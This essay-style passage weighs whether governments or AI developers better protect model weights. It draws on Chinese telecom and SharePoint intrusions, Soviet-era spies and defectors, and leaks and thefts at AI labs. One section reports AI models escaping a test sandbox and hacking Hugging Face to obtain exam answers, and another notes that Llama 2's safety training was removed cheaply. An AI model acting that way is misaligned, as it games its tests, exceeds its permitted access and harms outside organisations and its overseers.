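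The State Department said the Chinese hackers had entered only its unclassified email. The messages were still useful to China because they could show how American officials were preparing to negotiate with it.

### Salt Typhoon and the wiretap systems

In the autumn of 2024, American newspapers reported that a Chinese hacking group, which Microsoft named Salt Typhoon, had broken into several of the country's largest telephone companies. The group compromised at least nine telecommunications and internet providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. It collected records of who had called whom and targeted the phones of senior politicians, including Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. It entered through flaws in network equipment made by Fortinet and Cisco, according to Herald Business' *Congress says regulatory gaps let Chinese hackers into US telecom networks*.

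The hackers also got into the systems that phone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. The 1994 Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act requires these companies to build their networks so that police and the FBI can listen in with a court's permission. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA confirmed that the hackers had copied information covered by law enforcement requests under court orders. This information may be more valuable to a foreign intelligence service than the calls themselves, because it can show which of its own agents the FBI is watching. The government had required the companies to build this access and relied on them to secure it. A law requiring AI developers to give inspectors direct access to their systems could create the same problem.

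In June 2022, researchers working for CISA warned that outsiders could readily compromise American phone networks "from anywhere in the world". CISA kept the report secret for four years and resisted pressure from Congress to release it (Gallagher 2026, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*). Senator Ron Wyden says that if CISA had published the report in 2022, Congress would have had time to require better security and prevent the Salt Typhoon hacks.

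It is doubtful that publishing the report would have prevented the Salt Typhoon intrusions. One weakness it described was SS7, an old set of rules that phone networks use to connect calls. Two former officials told Gallagher that Salt Typhoon had not used SS7 to break in, and one said the group had used it only for early scouting. Congress would also have had to pass a law, and the carriers to carry it out, within about two years. But the secrecy kept the carriers' customers from protecting themselves against a risk they did not know about.

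The government's later response was weak. After the hacks, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that the wiretap law required carriers to secure their networks, but under a new chairman it withdrew the rule in late 2025 and accepted voluntary promises instead. Senator Maria Cantwell complained that AT&T and Verizon would not show her the outside security reviews that supposedly proved their networks were safe, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cantwell Says AT&T, Verizon Blocked Salt Typhoon Inquiry* (2026). The Financial Times reported that the Treasury planned sanctions on Chinese intelligence bodies but dropped them to protect a trade truce.

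A House committee said in August 2026 that the FCC had barred three Chinese state-owned carriers from American phone networks but had never made them remove their equipment from other companies' data centers. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one of the carriers' networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. This suggests, but does not prove, that the hackers came in that way.

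Salt Typhoon also entered government networks. The Defense Department found that the group had spent almost a year inside National Guard networks, according to ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system*. In January 2026 the Financial Times reported that the group had broken into email systems used by staff of the House committees on China, foreign affairs, intelligence and the armed services. Congress had discovered the intrusion in December, and a source told the newspaper it was unclear whether the hackers had read the messages. China denies the accusations (Singh 2026, *US Congress email breach linked to China's 'Salt Typhoon' spy campaign*).

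In December 2024 Anne Neuberger, a White House adviser, said that officials did not believe the telephone hackers had compromised any classified communications. The government encrypts classified calls before they enter a carrier's network, so a hacker inside AT&T could not understand them. Nobody has publicly reported that the hackers reached classified systems through the Guard or congressional intrusions, but the public accounts of both intrusions give few details.

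### SharePoint and the nuclear weapons agency

SharePoint is Microsoft software for storing and sharing documents, which customers can use in Microsoft's cloud or install on their own servers. On July 8, 2025, Microsoft released a fix for flaws that let outsiders take over customers' own servers, but the fix was incomplete and hackers found a way around it. On July 18, Eye Security, a Dutch company, noticed a wave of break-ins. Microsoft began issuing emergency fixes within days and said three groups based in China had been exploiting the flaws.

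The hackers also copied the secret keys that SharePoint servers use to check requests, so they could return after a customer installed the fix unless the customer also replaced the keys. Chinese hackers had done something similar in early 2021, when they exploited flaws in Exchange Server, Microsoft's email software that customers run on their own machines. According to GAO, they left behind small programs that gave them access even after the flaws were fixed. Microsoft believed that about 400,000 customers were at risk.

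The Energy Department said the SharePoint attacks reached it on July 18 and affected a very small number of systems, including some at the NNSA. Press reports said no classified information was known to have been lost. That autumn, the trade press reported that hackers had also broken into the NNSA's Kansas City plant through SharePoint. The plant makes most of the non-nuclear parts of American warheads. Nobody has shown that the hackers reached its classified systems or the machines that make the parts.

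The department said its heavy use of Microsoft's cloud was one reason the damage was small. Two years earlier, the State Department had been exposed to the stolen key because it kept its email in that cloud. Agency-run servers and cloud services have both failed to keep intruders out in the past few years. An agency that runs its own servers has to install every fix on time, while one that uses the cloud has to trust a company whose mistakes it cannot see.

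### Vendor or agency

| Intrusion | Route | Who noticed | Classified networks, on the public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Tampered software update | FireEye, a private company | Agencies reported no sign of entry |
| Microsoft email, 2023 | Stolen signing key | The State Department | Not reached, according to the department |
| Salt Typhoon, public since 2024 | Flaws in carriers' equipment | Not publicly settled | White House did not believe classified communications were compromised |
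| SharePoint, 2025 | Flaws in software on agencies' servers | Eye Security, a private company | No known loss |

In all four cases the hackers got in through a company's product or network, so the suppliers were more to blame than the agencies. But the agencies could have limited the damage by blocking Orion servers from connecting to unknown internet addresses, buying and reading the email logs, and requiring the carriers to meet a security standard.

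The government has less power over its suppliers than its size suggests. It cannot easily stop using Microsoft, for example. Until the 2023 theft, Microsoft could charge customers extra for the logs they needed to detect a failure in its security. The Cyber Safety Review Board wanted cloud companies to provide such logs free. It also wanted CISA to check every year which protections each major provider used and to publish the results, including the names of companies that refused to answer.

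Installing fixes faster can also cause outages. In November 2026, fixes for flaws found by AI systems disrupted banks, airlines and federal agencies, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. These were accidents rather than break-ins, but fear of this kind of failure led Microsoft to stop replacing its signing keys in 2021. Organizations that have just had an outage may put off the next fix.

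These intrusions weaken the claim that the state would protect model weights much better than private developers do. The government's best people were already defending the agencies the hackers entered, although they had little authority over the suppliers. The intrusions are not evidence that weights are safer in private hands, because private AI developers also depend on Microsoft, the phone companies and thousands of smaller suppliers.

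### The end of the review board

The Cyber Safety Review Board's work on Microsoft was unusually useful because the board had access to the company, published what it learned and named the mistakes. In late 2024 it began a review of Salt Typhoon. On the new administration's first day in January 2025, the acting secretary of homeland security ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees, including the board's. His memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. Cybersecurity Dive reported at the time that the board's future was unclear.

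A group of senators asked the department that May to reinstate the board. Their letter said the board's uncertain future had undermined preparations against cyberattacks (Senator Warner's office, 2025). The board has not published a review of Salt Typhoon. In November 2026, members of both parties proposed a new board to investigate both cyberattacks and failures involving AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

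The board could not give companies orders or force witnesses to testify. Without the board, though, the public would probably still believe Microsoft's crash report theory. The government's willingness to investigate its suppliers also changes with elections, and a state AI project would have to protect weights through several administrations.

### Whether air gaps solve the problem

None of the four campaigns is publicly known to have reached a classified network. This is good but not conclusive evidence that separating networks works against remote hackers. Agencies have reasons to keep quiet about classified losses, and "no evidence" may mean only that they kept poor logs. After SolarWinds, GAO found that agencies had preserved data unevenly, which limited the evidence investigators could collect.

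Air-gapped networks still run commercial software, and someone has to bring in the updates. If an agency had installed the tampered version of Orion on such a network, it would have installed the back door too. But the back door could not have contacted the hackers, so they would have needed another way to send instructions in and get data out.

Malware has crossed the air gap before. In 2008, an infected flash drive plugged into a military laptop in the Middle East put a spying program on the Pentagon's classified and unclassified networks. NSA analysts reportedly noticed the program trying to send signals out, and the cleanup took more than a year. The government has never publicly said whether any secrets escaped. The Pentagon banned flash drives for a time, but Chelsea Manning later copied classified files onto a disc.

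Suppliers also provided a way into Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges there and which most researchers attribute to the United States and Israel, first infected several Iranian companies. It probably reached the air-gapped plant on a contractor's equipment. Sabotage is easier than theft in one respect, because the attacker only has to get a small program in. Someone stealing model weights has to bring out a very large file, which probably takes an insider like Peter Williams of Trenchant.

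The US government also depends on companies to run some of its classified computers. Amazon has operated separate data centers for the CIA for more than a decade. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to supply cloud services for both classified and unclassified work, under contracts worth up to $9 billion. Cleared staff run the classified clouds, which are cut off from the internet. Controls on the unclassified systems have been looser. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft engineers in China had been helping maintain some of the Pentagon's cloud systems, which held sensitive but unclassified data. Americans with clearances, called "digital escorts", typed in the engineers' commands, but some lacked the skill to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft said it would stop using engineers in China for this work.

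A government AI project could avoid most of the attacks described here by training its models on a network like the classified ones, though its chips and other hardware would still come from outside suppliers. Working with outside partners would bring the risks back. CSIS warns that much of the national laboratories' work with AI companies happens in cloud services and shared computing systems outside the classified networks. Each new partner gives hackers another way to reach valuable data without breaking into a weapons laboratory.

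## Leaks and defections from Soviet secret programs

The Soviet Union lost secrets even though, for decades, it did not let the people who knew them choose where they lived, travel abroad or talk to reporters. CIA histories and the accounts of former Soviet scientists now show much of what it lost. The United States lets most people who know its secrets do all three, and a government that forbids them might keep its secrets better.

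### Closed cities and exit visas

The Soviet government did much of its nuclear weapons work in closed cities, which it left off public maps and let people enter only with a permit. Officials called the town around the main bomb laboratory Arzamas-16, as though it were a postal district of another city. Soviet citizens had internal passports and needed official permission to live in a particular city. They also needed exit visas to go abroad, and people with secret jobs rarely got them. The criminal code treated fleeing the country as treason, which could carry the death penalty. Security offices that worked with the KGB controlled the documents at secret institutes.

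These measures worked well at first. Soviet spies got the design of the American bomb, but nobody has publicly identified a Western spy who did the same inside the Soviet laboratories. On September 20, 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet nuclear test, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

The missile program was almost as hard to see into. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, call it the CIA's "most critical and elusive intelligence problem" in its first 20 years of strategic research. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took advantage of the secrecy. His strategy depended partly on the Americans overestimating how many long-range missiles he had, according to Parkinson (1972) in *Penkovskiy's Legacy and Strategic Research*. Closed cities could not stop American satellites from photographing the country, and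 the photographs later exposed the bluff.

### Oleg Penkovsky

Penkovsky was a colonel in the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. While serving in Turkey he fell out with his KGB colleagues, and Moscow recalled him in 1956. According to Burkett's *The True Story Behind the Movie "The Courier"* (2022), Penkovsky had decided to defect by 1959 and was collecting secrets to trade for a new life in the West. During eight months at an artillery academy he copied out 1,500 pages of data on rockets and missiles, which he hid at his uncle's country house.

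Penkovsky first approached the Americans in August 1960 by handing letters to two students in Moscow, but he did not meet Western intelligence officers until April 1961. His superiors would not post him abroad with his family, but they let him travel with trade delegations. On two trips to London and one to Paris, he met CIA and British officers more than 40 times. In Moscow he borrowed secret manuals from a GRU library, signed for each one, and photographed them in a small office.

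The KGB knew that Roderick Chisholm, whose wife collected Penkovsky's film, was Britain's intelligence chief in Moscow. It had also photographed Greville Wynne, the British businessman who acted as Penkovsky's go-between, entering the Chisholms' apartment. The GRU explained that Wynne was Penkovsky's source of Western industrial secrets. The KGB arrested Penkovsky in September 1962, after he had spied for about 17 months, and the state executed him the following May.

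A month after the arrest, his material helped American analysts identify the missiles that the Soviet Union had shipped to Cuba and estimate when they would be ready to fire. To keep the shipment secret, Soviet officials had carried every message by hand and named the operation after an Arctic town to mislead their own staff, according to Heitchue (2022). The secret lasted until an American spy plane photographed the launch sites.

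Penkovsky's documents remained useful after his death because Soviet military thinking changed slowly and a new naval weapon took about ten years to develop. Parkinson was still using them to interpret new Soviet plans a decade later.

### Adolf Tolkachev

Tolkachev designed radar at a research institute in Moscow. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003) describes how he first approached the CIA's Moscow chief at a gas station in January 1977. CIA headquarters told its staff to ignore him because the KGB often sent false volunteers, known as dangles, to trap American officers. He kept trying for more than a year, but no CIA officer met him until January 1979. The KGB's use of dangles had delayed a genuine spy by two years, even though the KGB did not know he existed.

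Over the next six years Tolkachev supplied documents on the radar, missiles and electronics of Soviet fighter aircraft, often before the equipment was in service. American military officials said the early material alone had saved them up to five years of research. In 1979 the US Air Force reversed its plans for the electronics of one of its newest fighters because of his information.

Tolkachev borrowed documents from the institute's library, took them home under his coat at lunchtime and photographed them while his family was out. In December 1979 the institute began making staff leave their building passes at the library when they borrowed secret papers, which stopped him from taking them home. It dropped the rule two months later, after the women who made up most of the staff complained that they couldn't go shopping at lunch because the library was closed then and they couldn't get their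 passes back. At his next meeting, in June 1980, Tolkachev handed over almost 200 rolls of film.

The institute later restored the rule and then made it stricter. The CIA forged a building pass for him, but it took more than a year to get the color right, and the institute soon changed the design. By October 1984 he was delivering only about 90 photographs and some notes at a meeting, partly because the CIA had told him to stop taking documents home. But the pass rule probably protected more secrets than the threat of execution, which had never deterred him. He had asked the CIA for a poison pill and kept spying after it refused.

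In April 1983 security staff at the institute asked for the names of everyone who knew about a target-recognition system that Tolkachev had just described to the CIA. He burned his spying equipment and for several days put a poison pill under his tongue whenever his boss called him in. The KGB did not catch him until two years later, probably with the help of Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA trainee. The agency had prepared Howard to handle Tolkachev in Moscow but dismissed him after he failed to satisfy its security investigators. The Soviet Union executed Tolkachev in 1986.

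### Vladimir Vetrov

Vetrov, a KGB colonel, evaluated Western technology that Soviet spies had stolen. He had served in Paris, where a French contact helped him hide an embarrassing incident from Soviet officials, according to Oleson (2024). In 1981 Vetrov began passing KGB documents to French intelligence, which code-named him "Farewell". He eventually handed over 4,000 documents, which named more than 200 officers who were collecting technology abroad and listed what the Soviets still wanted.

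France shared the documents with the United States and its allies, which expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources. Weiss says in *The Farewell Dossier* that the CIA also used the shopping list to plant flawed computer chips and designs. He proposed that operation himself, so his claim that it was a great success needs independent support.

Vetrov's spying lasted less than a year. In early 1982 he stabbed a fellow KGB officer to death in a Moscow park and wounded a woman. Investigators eventually uncovered his espionage, and the state executed him in 1983. The KGB had not noticed that one of its own evaluators was copying its files, and without the killing it might not have noticed for years.

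### Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen

Much of the KGB's success against Western spies came from American traitors. Aldrich Ames, who ran the CIA's counterintelligence work against the Soviet Union, began selling secrets to the KGB in April 1985. That June he named most of the CIA's important Soviet sources, including Tolkachev, whom the KGB had already arrested or was about to arrest. The Soviet Union executed at least ten people Ames had betrayed.

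The CIA saw its sources disappear within months, but Ames was not arrested until February 1994. He had paid cash for a $540,000 house and passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. Investigators eventually matched his bank deposits to his meetings with a Soviet diplomat.

Robert Hanssen, who worked on Soviet counterintelligence at the FBI, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. He named several Soviet officers who were working for the Americans and revealed that the FBI had dug a tunnel under the Soviet embassy in Washington. During those years the FBI never gave him a polygraph test, and it once assigned him to study possible traitors among its own staff. It suspected an innocent CIA officer until it bought part of Hanssen's KGB file from a former Russian intelligence officer.

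Wippl (2010) points out in *The CIA and Tolkachev vs. the KGB/SVR and Ames* that Tolkachev and Ames both volunteered to spy. Neither side's vetting stopped them. The KGB's success in finding Western spies in the 1980s is weak evidence that closed cities and exit visas worked, because the KGB could find the spies by paying an American who already knew their names.

The two men's cases also weaken the argument for relying on the state's counterintelligence staff. Those staff have to know who the sources are, so a traitor among them is especially dangerous.

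### The germ-weapons program

The Soviet Union's best-kept large secret was probably its biological weapons program. The country signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and at about the same time started a new program that used genetic engineering to make germs more useful as weapons. Several thousand people worked on it for Biopreparat, a network of laboratories disguised as a commercial organization, according to The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*.

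In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the KGB seized hospital records, though two local pathologists hid some of their notes and tissue samples. The United States blamed an accident with germ weapons, but some Western scientists found the meat story plausible. It remained the official explanation for 13 years, until President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time, admitted in May 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

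Biopreparat stayed secret for about as long. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its main institutes, was finally allowed to travel to the West. He went to the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. The program he described to the British was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The travel ban had worked for some 15 years before a single trip by one well-placed scientist exposed much of what it had protected.

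Soviet leaders kept denying the biological weapons program after Pasechnik defected. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published internal documents from the months that followed. The Foreign Ministry proposed exchanging some information with the Americans but backed down when the defense minister objected that this would contradict earlier denials. After the British and American ambassadors protested privately in May 1990, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a misleading account of the program. That August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons. He later alluded to the episode in his memoirs and wrote that "lying is always unproductive."

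By then the lies deceived mainly the public, and the West helped sustain them by raising the issue in private. British readers did not learn Pasechnik's name until The Spectator (1993) published it in January 1993.

The Soviet biological weapons program enforced compartmentation more strictly at the top than in its laboratories. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) found that even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how the leadership made its decisions. But military scientists told civilian colleagues things the civilians were not supposed to know, sometimes while relaxing together. Much of what historians know about the military side comes from those conversations.

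Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director and the former head of one of its largest production plants, defected in the fall of 1992, according to slides from the University of Maryland (2013). He gave American officials many more details. But the Soviet Union had already collapsed by then, so his defection is weak evidence of whether its controls worked. All the documents from the time about the offensive program are still classified, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes two historians who say Russia has made it a crime to reveal information about the program.

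### Vil Mirzayanov and the nerve agents

In the early 1970s Soviet chemists began developing a new family of nerve agents, later known as Novichok. Mirzayanov, a chemist at the Moscow institute in charge of the program, helped run its defenses against foreign spies. His job included checking whether chemicals escaping from the plants could reveal the program. He found dangerous levels of contamination near the institute.

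In September 1992 Mirzayanov and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, described the secret program in the newspaper Moscow News, while Russia was preparing to sign a treaty banning chemical weapons. The security service arrested Mirzayanov that October for revealing state secrets, and the charges helped confirm that the secrets were real. Prosecutors dropped the case in March 1994, after protests from scientists and politicians in Russia and abroad.

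Mirzayanov's disclosure of the Novichok program was a public leak, like those Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden later made, but it came only after censorship had ended. The program had stayed out of the press for about 20 years. Its chemistry stayed secret until 2008, when Mirzayanov published formulas in a book. In 2018 someone used a Novichok agent to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England, and the British government blamed Russia.

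### China

China is a more recent test case, though outsiders know much less about it. Its government restricts travel by many officials, monitors communications closely and can execute spies.

The CIA nevertheless had good sources inside the Chinese government by 2010. The New York Times reported in 2017 that some had become disillusioned with official corruption. Between late 2010 and the end of 2012, China killed or imprisoned as many as 20 of the agency's sources. According to the newspaper, the authorities shot one man in front of his colleagues in the courtyard of a government building.

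American investigators disagreed about how China had found the network. Some suspected a traitor and focused on Jerry Chun Shing Lee, who had left the CIA in 2007. In 2012 FBI agents found notebooks in his luggage containing the real names of CIA sources. In 2019 a court sentenced him to 19 years in prison for conspiring to give defense information to China, but prosecutors did not publicly prove that he had caused the losses. Foreign Policy reported in 2018 that China had also broken into the internet-based system the CIA used to communicate with its sources. In either case, China would have found the spies because the CIA failed to protect their identities.

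Chinese controls have also failed without American help. In 2016 state television reported that a court had sentenced Huang Yu, a computer technician who had worked at a cryptography institute, to death for selling about 150,000 classified documents to a foreign government. By the Chinese government's own account, he spied from 2002 to 2011, about half as long as John Walker did. He continued after losing his job by getting material through relatives.

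China also relies on contractors, and at least one has had its files leaked. In February 2024 someone posted to GitHub more than 500 files from i-Soon, a company that hacked foreign targets for the police and intelligence services. The files included price lists, records of targets in about 20 countries and territories, and chats in which employees complained about their pay. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers with hacking.

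Six months later, journalists and human rights groups published findings from more than 100,000 documents leaked from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that builds internet censorship systems. The files showed that the company had supplied them to several foreign governments, including those of Myanmar and Pakistan.

### What harsh controls prevent and what they provoke

Harsh controls work well against open leaks. A Soviet official who disapproved of a secret program had no newspaper to take it to and could not easily mail documents abroad. Tolkachev considered writing leaflets against the government but decided they would be useless. He also ruled out contacting dissidents, because "based on the slightest suspicion, I would be totally isolated or liquidated." He chose to spy for the CIA instead. In his case, repression prevented a protest that would have revealed little, but it led to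 spying that set the Soviet military back by years.

It also gave him a reason to spy. The government had executed his wife's mother in 1938 and sent her father to a labor camp, which he told the CIA was a key part of his motivation. The CIA still looks for such people, and in May 2025 it released Mandarin-language videos aimed at Chinese officials who feared being purged.

But repression does not explain every betrayal. Penkovsky's stalled career could have made him resentful in any country, and Ames sold secrets for money while living in a free one. The record also overrepresents Soviet failures because the CIA has chosen to publish the stories of its best spies, and we don't know how many people stayed silent out of fear.

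The secrets that lasted longest were about activity inside closed buildings, such as the size of Biopreparat or the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Outsiders needed a witness to learn them, and the state could threaten witnesses or keep them in the country. Soviet controls did much less to protect documents that one trusted person could copy and hand to a foreign intelligence officer in the same city, and model weights are more like those documents.

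## Security failures at AI developers and defense contractors

Governments have lost warhead data, cipher keys and hacking tools, but we can't tell from those losses whether model weights are safer with the AI developers that hold them now. Developers have had valuable weights to guard for only a few years, while defense contractors have kept sensitive military data on their own computers for decades and so have a longer record.

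### Leaked weights

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a set of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The leak required no break-in, because only a license agreement barred approved researchers from sharing the files. Hobbyists were soon running the smallest model on laptops. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not recall the rest, and that July it let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2.

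People who have a model's weights can remove the developer's safeguards. Jeffrey Ladish used to work on security at Anthropic and now runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he said his group had removed Llama 2's safety training for a few hundred dollars. A thief could probably do the same to a stolen closed model.

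In January 2024, an unreleased model from the French developer Mistral appeared online. Mistral had given a copy to an early customer, and its chief executive said that one of the customer's employees had leaked it. The loss was small because the model was an old one built on Llama 2. A government that shared a model with its contractors and allies would be taking the same risk with a more capable model.

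### No publicly known theft by a state

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known case of a state stealing the weights of a leading closed model. Anonymous insiders told Harris and Harris that this has happened, but nobody has published evidence to support them. Ladish also said in 2024 that he expected it had already happened. He argued that most state hacking never comes to light, noting that most of the targets in leaked NSA records don't appear in any public disclosure. His argument is a good reason to doubt that the lack of known thefts means the weights are safe, but it isn't evidence about any particular lab.

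There is a little evidence on the other side. Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, lets a company copy some of a rival's abilities without its weights. In September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of doing this to its Claude models. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, through over 3,500 accounts it called fraudulent, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that the three agencies had warned about six Chinese firms, and that the warning also covered OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models.

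A company that already had Claude's weights would have little reason to go to this trouble, so these firms probably didn't have them. A Chinese intelligence service might still have a copy that it wasn't sharing.

Tighter control of the weights also can't prevent distillation, because distillation uses a model's answers, and anyone who sells access to the model provides them to customers, whoever owns the servers.

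### The intruder at OpenAI

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, early in 2023, and taken details about the design of its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company built and stored its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no customer data. They did not tell the FBI either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

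That belief may have been correct, but OpenAI was poorly equipped to check it. The FBI is much better than a software company at identifying hackers, and it can't investigate a break-in that nobody reports. A spy would also have had good reason to target the forum, since people discuss algorithmic secrets on forums like it. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cites the intrusion in arguing that federal agencies should share classified warnings with developers. Developers also need to warn the government. According to a former researcher quoted by Harris and Harris, labs were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government.

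The law has changed only slightly since then. SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report certain incidents to the state. Copying model weights counts only if someone is killed or injured as a result. If a foreign spy service copied a model and kept quiet about it, nobody would be physically hurt, so the developer would probably not have to report it.

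### Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft from an AI developer happened at Google. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), the original indictment, describes defenses that many government agencies lacked. Google had guards and badge readers, required a second proof of identity at login, recorded file transfers to outside accounts and limited the network access of employees who traveled to China. It let only some employees see the designs of its AI data centers, and Ding was one of them because he wrote software for those centers.

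From May 2022 to May 2023, Ding copied the contents of confidential files into the notes program on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded more than 500 of them to a personal account. Meanwhile, a Chinese startup offered him a job as chief technology officer, and he later founded his own startup, Zhisuan. Zhisuan wrote in one document that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

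Google first noticed Ding uploading files on December 2, 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. Google had logs of his earlier uploads but did not find them until December 29, 19 months after the first one. By then it had received a tip about his startup, according to The Wire China. Security footage showed that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office entrance while he was in China. The FBI carried out its first search on January 6, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

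Google had the logs that the CIA's hacking center lacked, and investigators used them to reconstruct the theft quickly. But the logs gave no protection until investigators had a reason to look at them.

Ding took designs for Google's AI chips, for the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and for a custom network card, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He did not take model weights. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria called the thefts "ad hoc,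 disorganized and feeble" in his ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding still went unnoticed for 19 months at a company with Google's resources, so a professional might have gone undetected for much longer.

On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison, a $25,000 fine and about $189,000 in restitution, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Peter Williams, who sold Trenchant's hacking tools to a Russian broker, got more than seven years for the same kind of crime, so the law would have allowed a much longer sentence for Ding. Ding's lawyers said Zhisuan was defunct, and there is no public evidence that anyone built a supercomputer from the files. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the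 United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

### Engineers who change jobs

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li. It accused him of copying confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI, and said he had sold about $7 million of xAI stock around the same time. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. In September xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI employees to obtain its secrets, which OpenAI denied. These are one side's claims in civil litigation, and xAI had an obvious interest in making a rival's recruiting look improper.

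Most knowledge that moves between labs leaves no such trail. California, where most of the leading American labs are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. China can also hire people who have worked at American labs.

### Unauthorized users of Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave about 40 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too good at finding software vulnerabilities to release to the public. The same day, a few people in a private Discord group began using it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to a Bloomberg report described in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The group guessed where to find the model using information that hackers had stolen from Mercor, a startup that helps train AI models. Two weeks later they still had access. Anthropic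 said it was investigating a vendor's systems and had "no evidence" that its own were affected, according to Tech Brew (2026).

The case is embarrassing for Anthropic but much less serious than a theft of weights. The group could query the model but had no copy of it, so Anthropic could end their access by closing the route they used. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, argued that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence that China had access, though he was right that thousands of people at the chosen companies probably did. Fortune had learned of the model earlier from details Anthropic left in a publicly accessible database.

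### Agents that escaped their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment during an exam in hacking. They used a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet. They inferred that the exam answers were stored at Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, and broke into its systems, according to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Anthropic then checked its records and found that its models had also hacked three outside organizations during tests. A misunderstanding with an outside company had left Anthropic's test environment connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out.

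These were containment failures in which nobody stole anything from OpenAI or Anthropic, so a count of thefts from AI labs should leave them out. Still, protecting weights would depend partly on a developer knowing whether a system is cut off from the internet, and Anthropic was wrong about this from April until the audit in late July. In *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, Gallagher, Manson and Robertson quote Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that many in his field would see this as "sloppy".

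### What developers promise

In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard for its most capable models. The standard limited how fast data could leave the company's network, to slow the theft of a large weights file, and required a second person to approve access to weights. The company said the standard was meant to stop criminals and similar groups, but not the most capable states. That month it also narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders. That category would include a trained spy, but probably not Ding.

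Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both said openly that they cannot promise to keep out the best state hackers. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and turned some firm commitments into public goals. It argued that no company could reach the highest level of security alone, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. Google DeepMind's framework, as of 2025, recommends security levels for models with dangerous capabilities but warns that one developer's precautions achieve much less if the others don't take them too.

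In 2024 Ladish guessed that most labs were between levels two and three on the RAND research institute's five-level security scale, whose top level is meant to stop the most capable states. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put both Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three of five, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*. If the reviews used RAND's scale and Ladish's guess was about right, the labs' ratings barely changed in nearly three years, while their models became far more capable.

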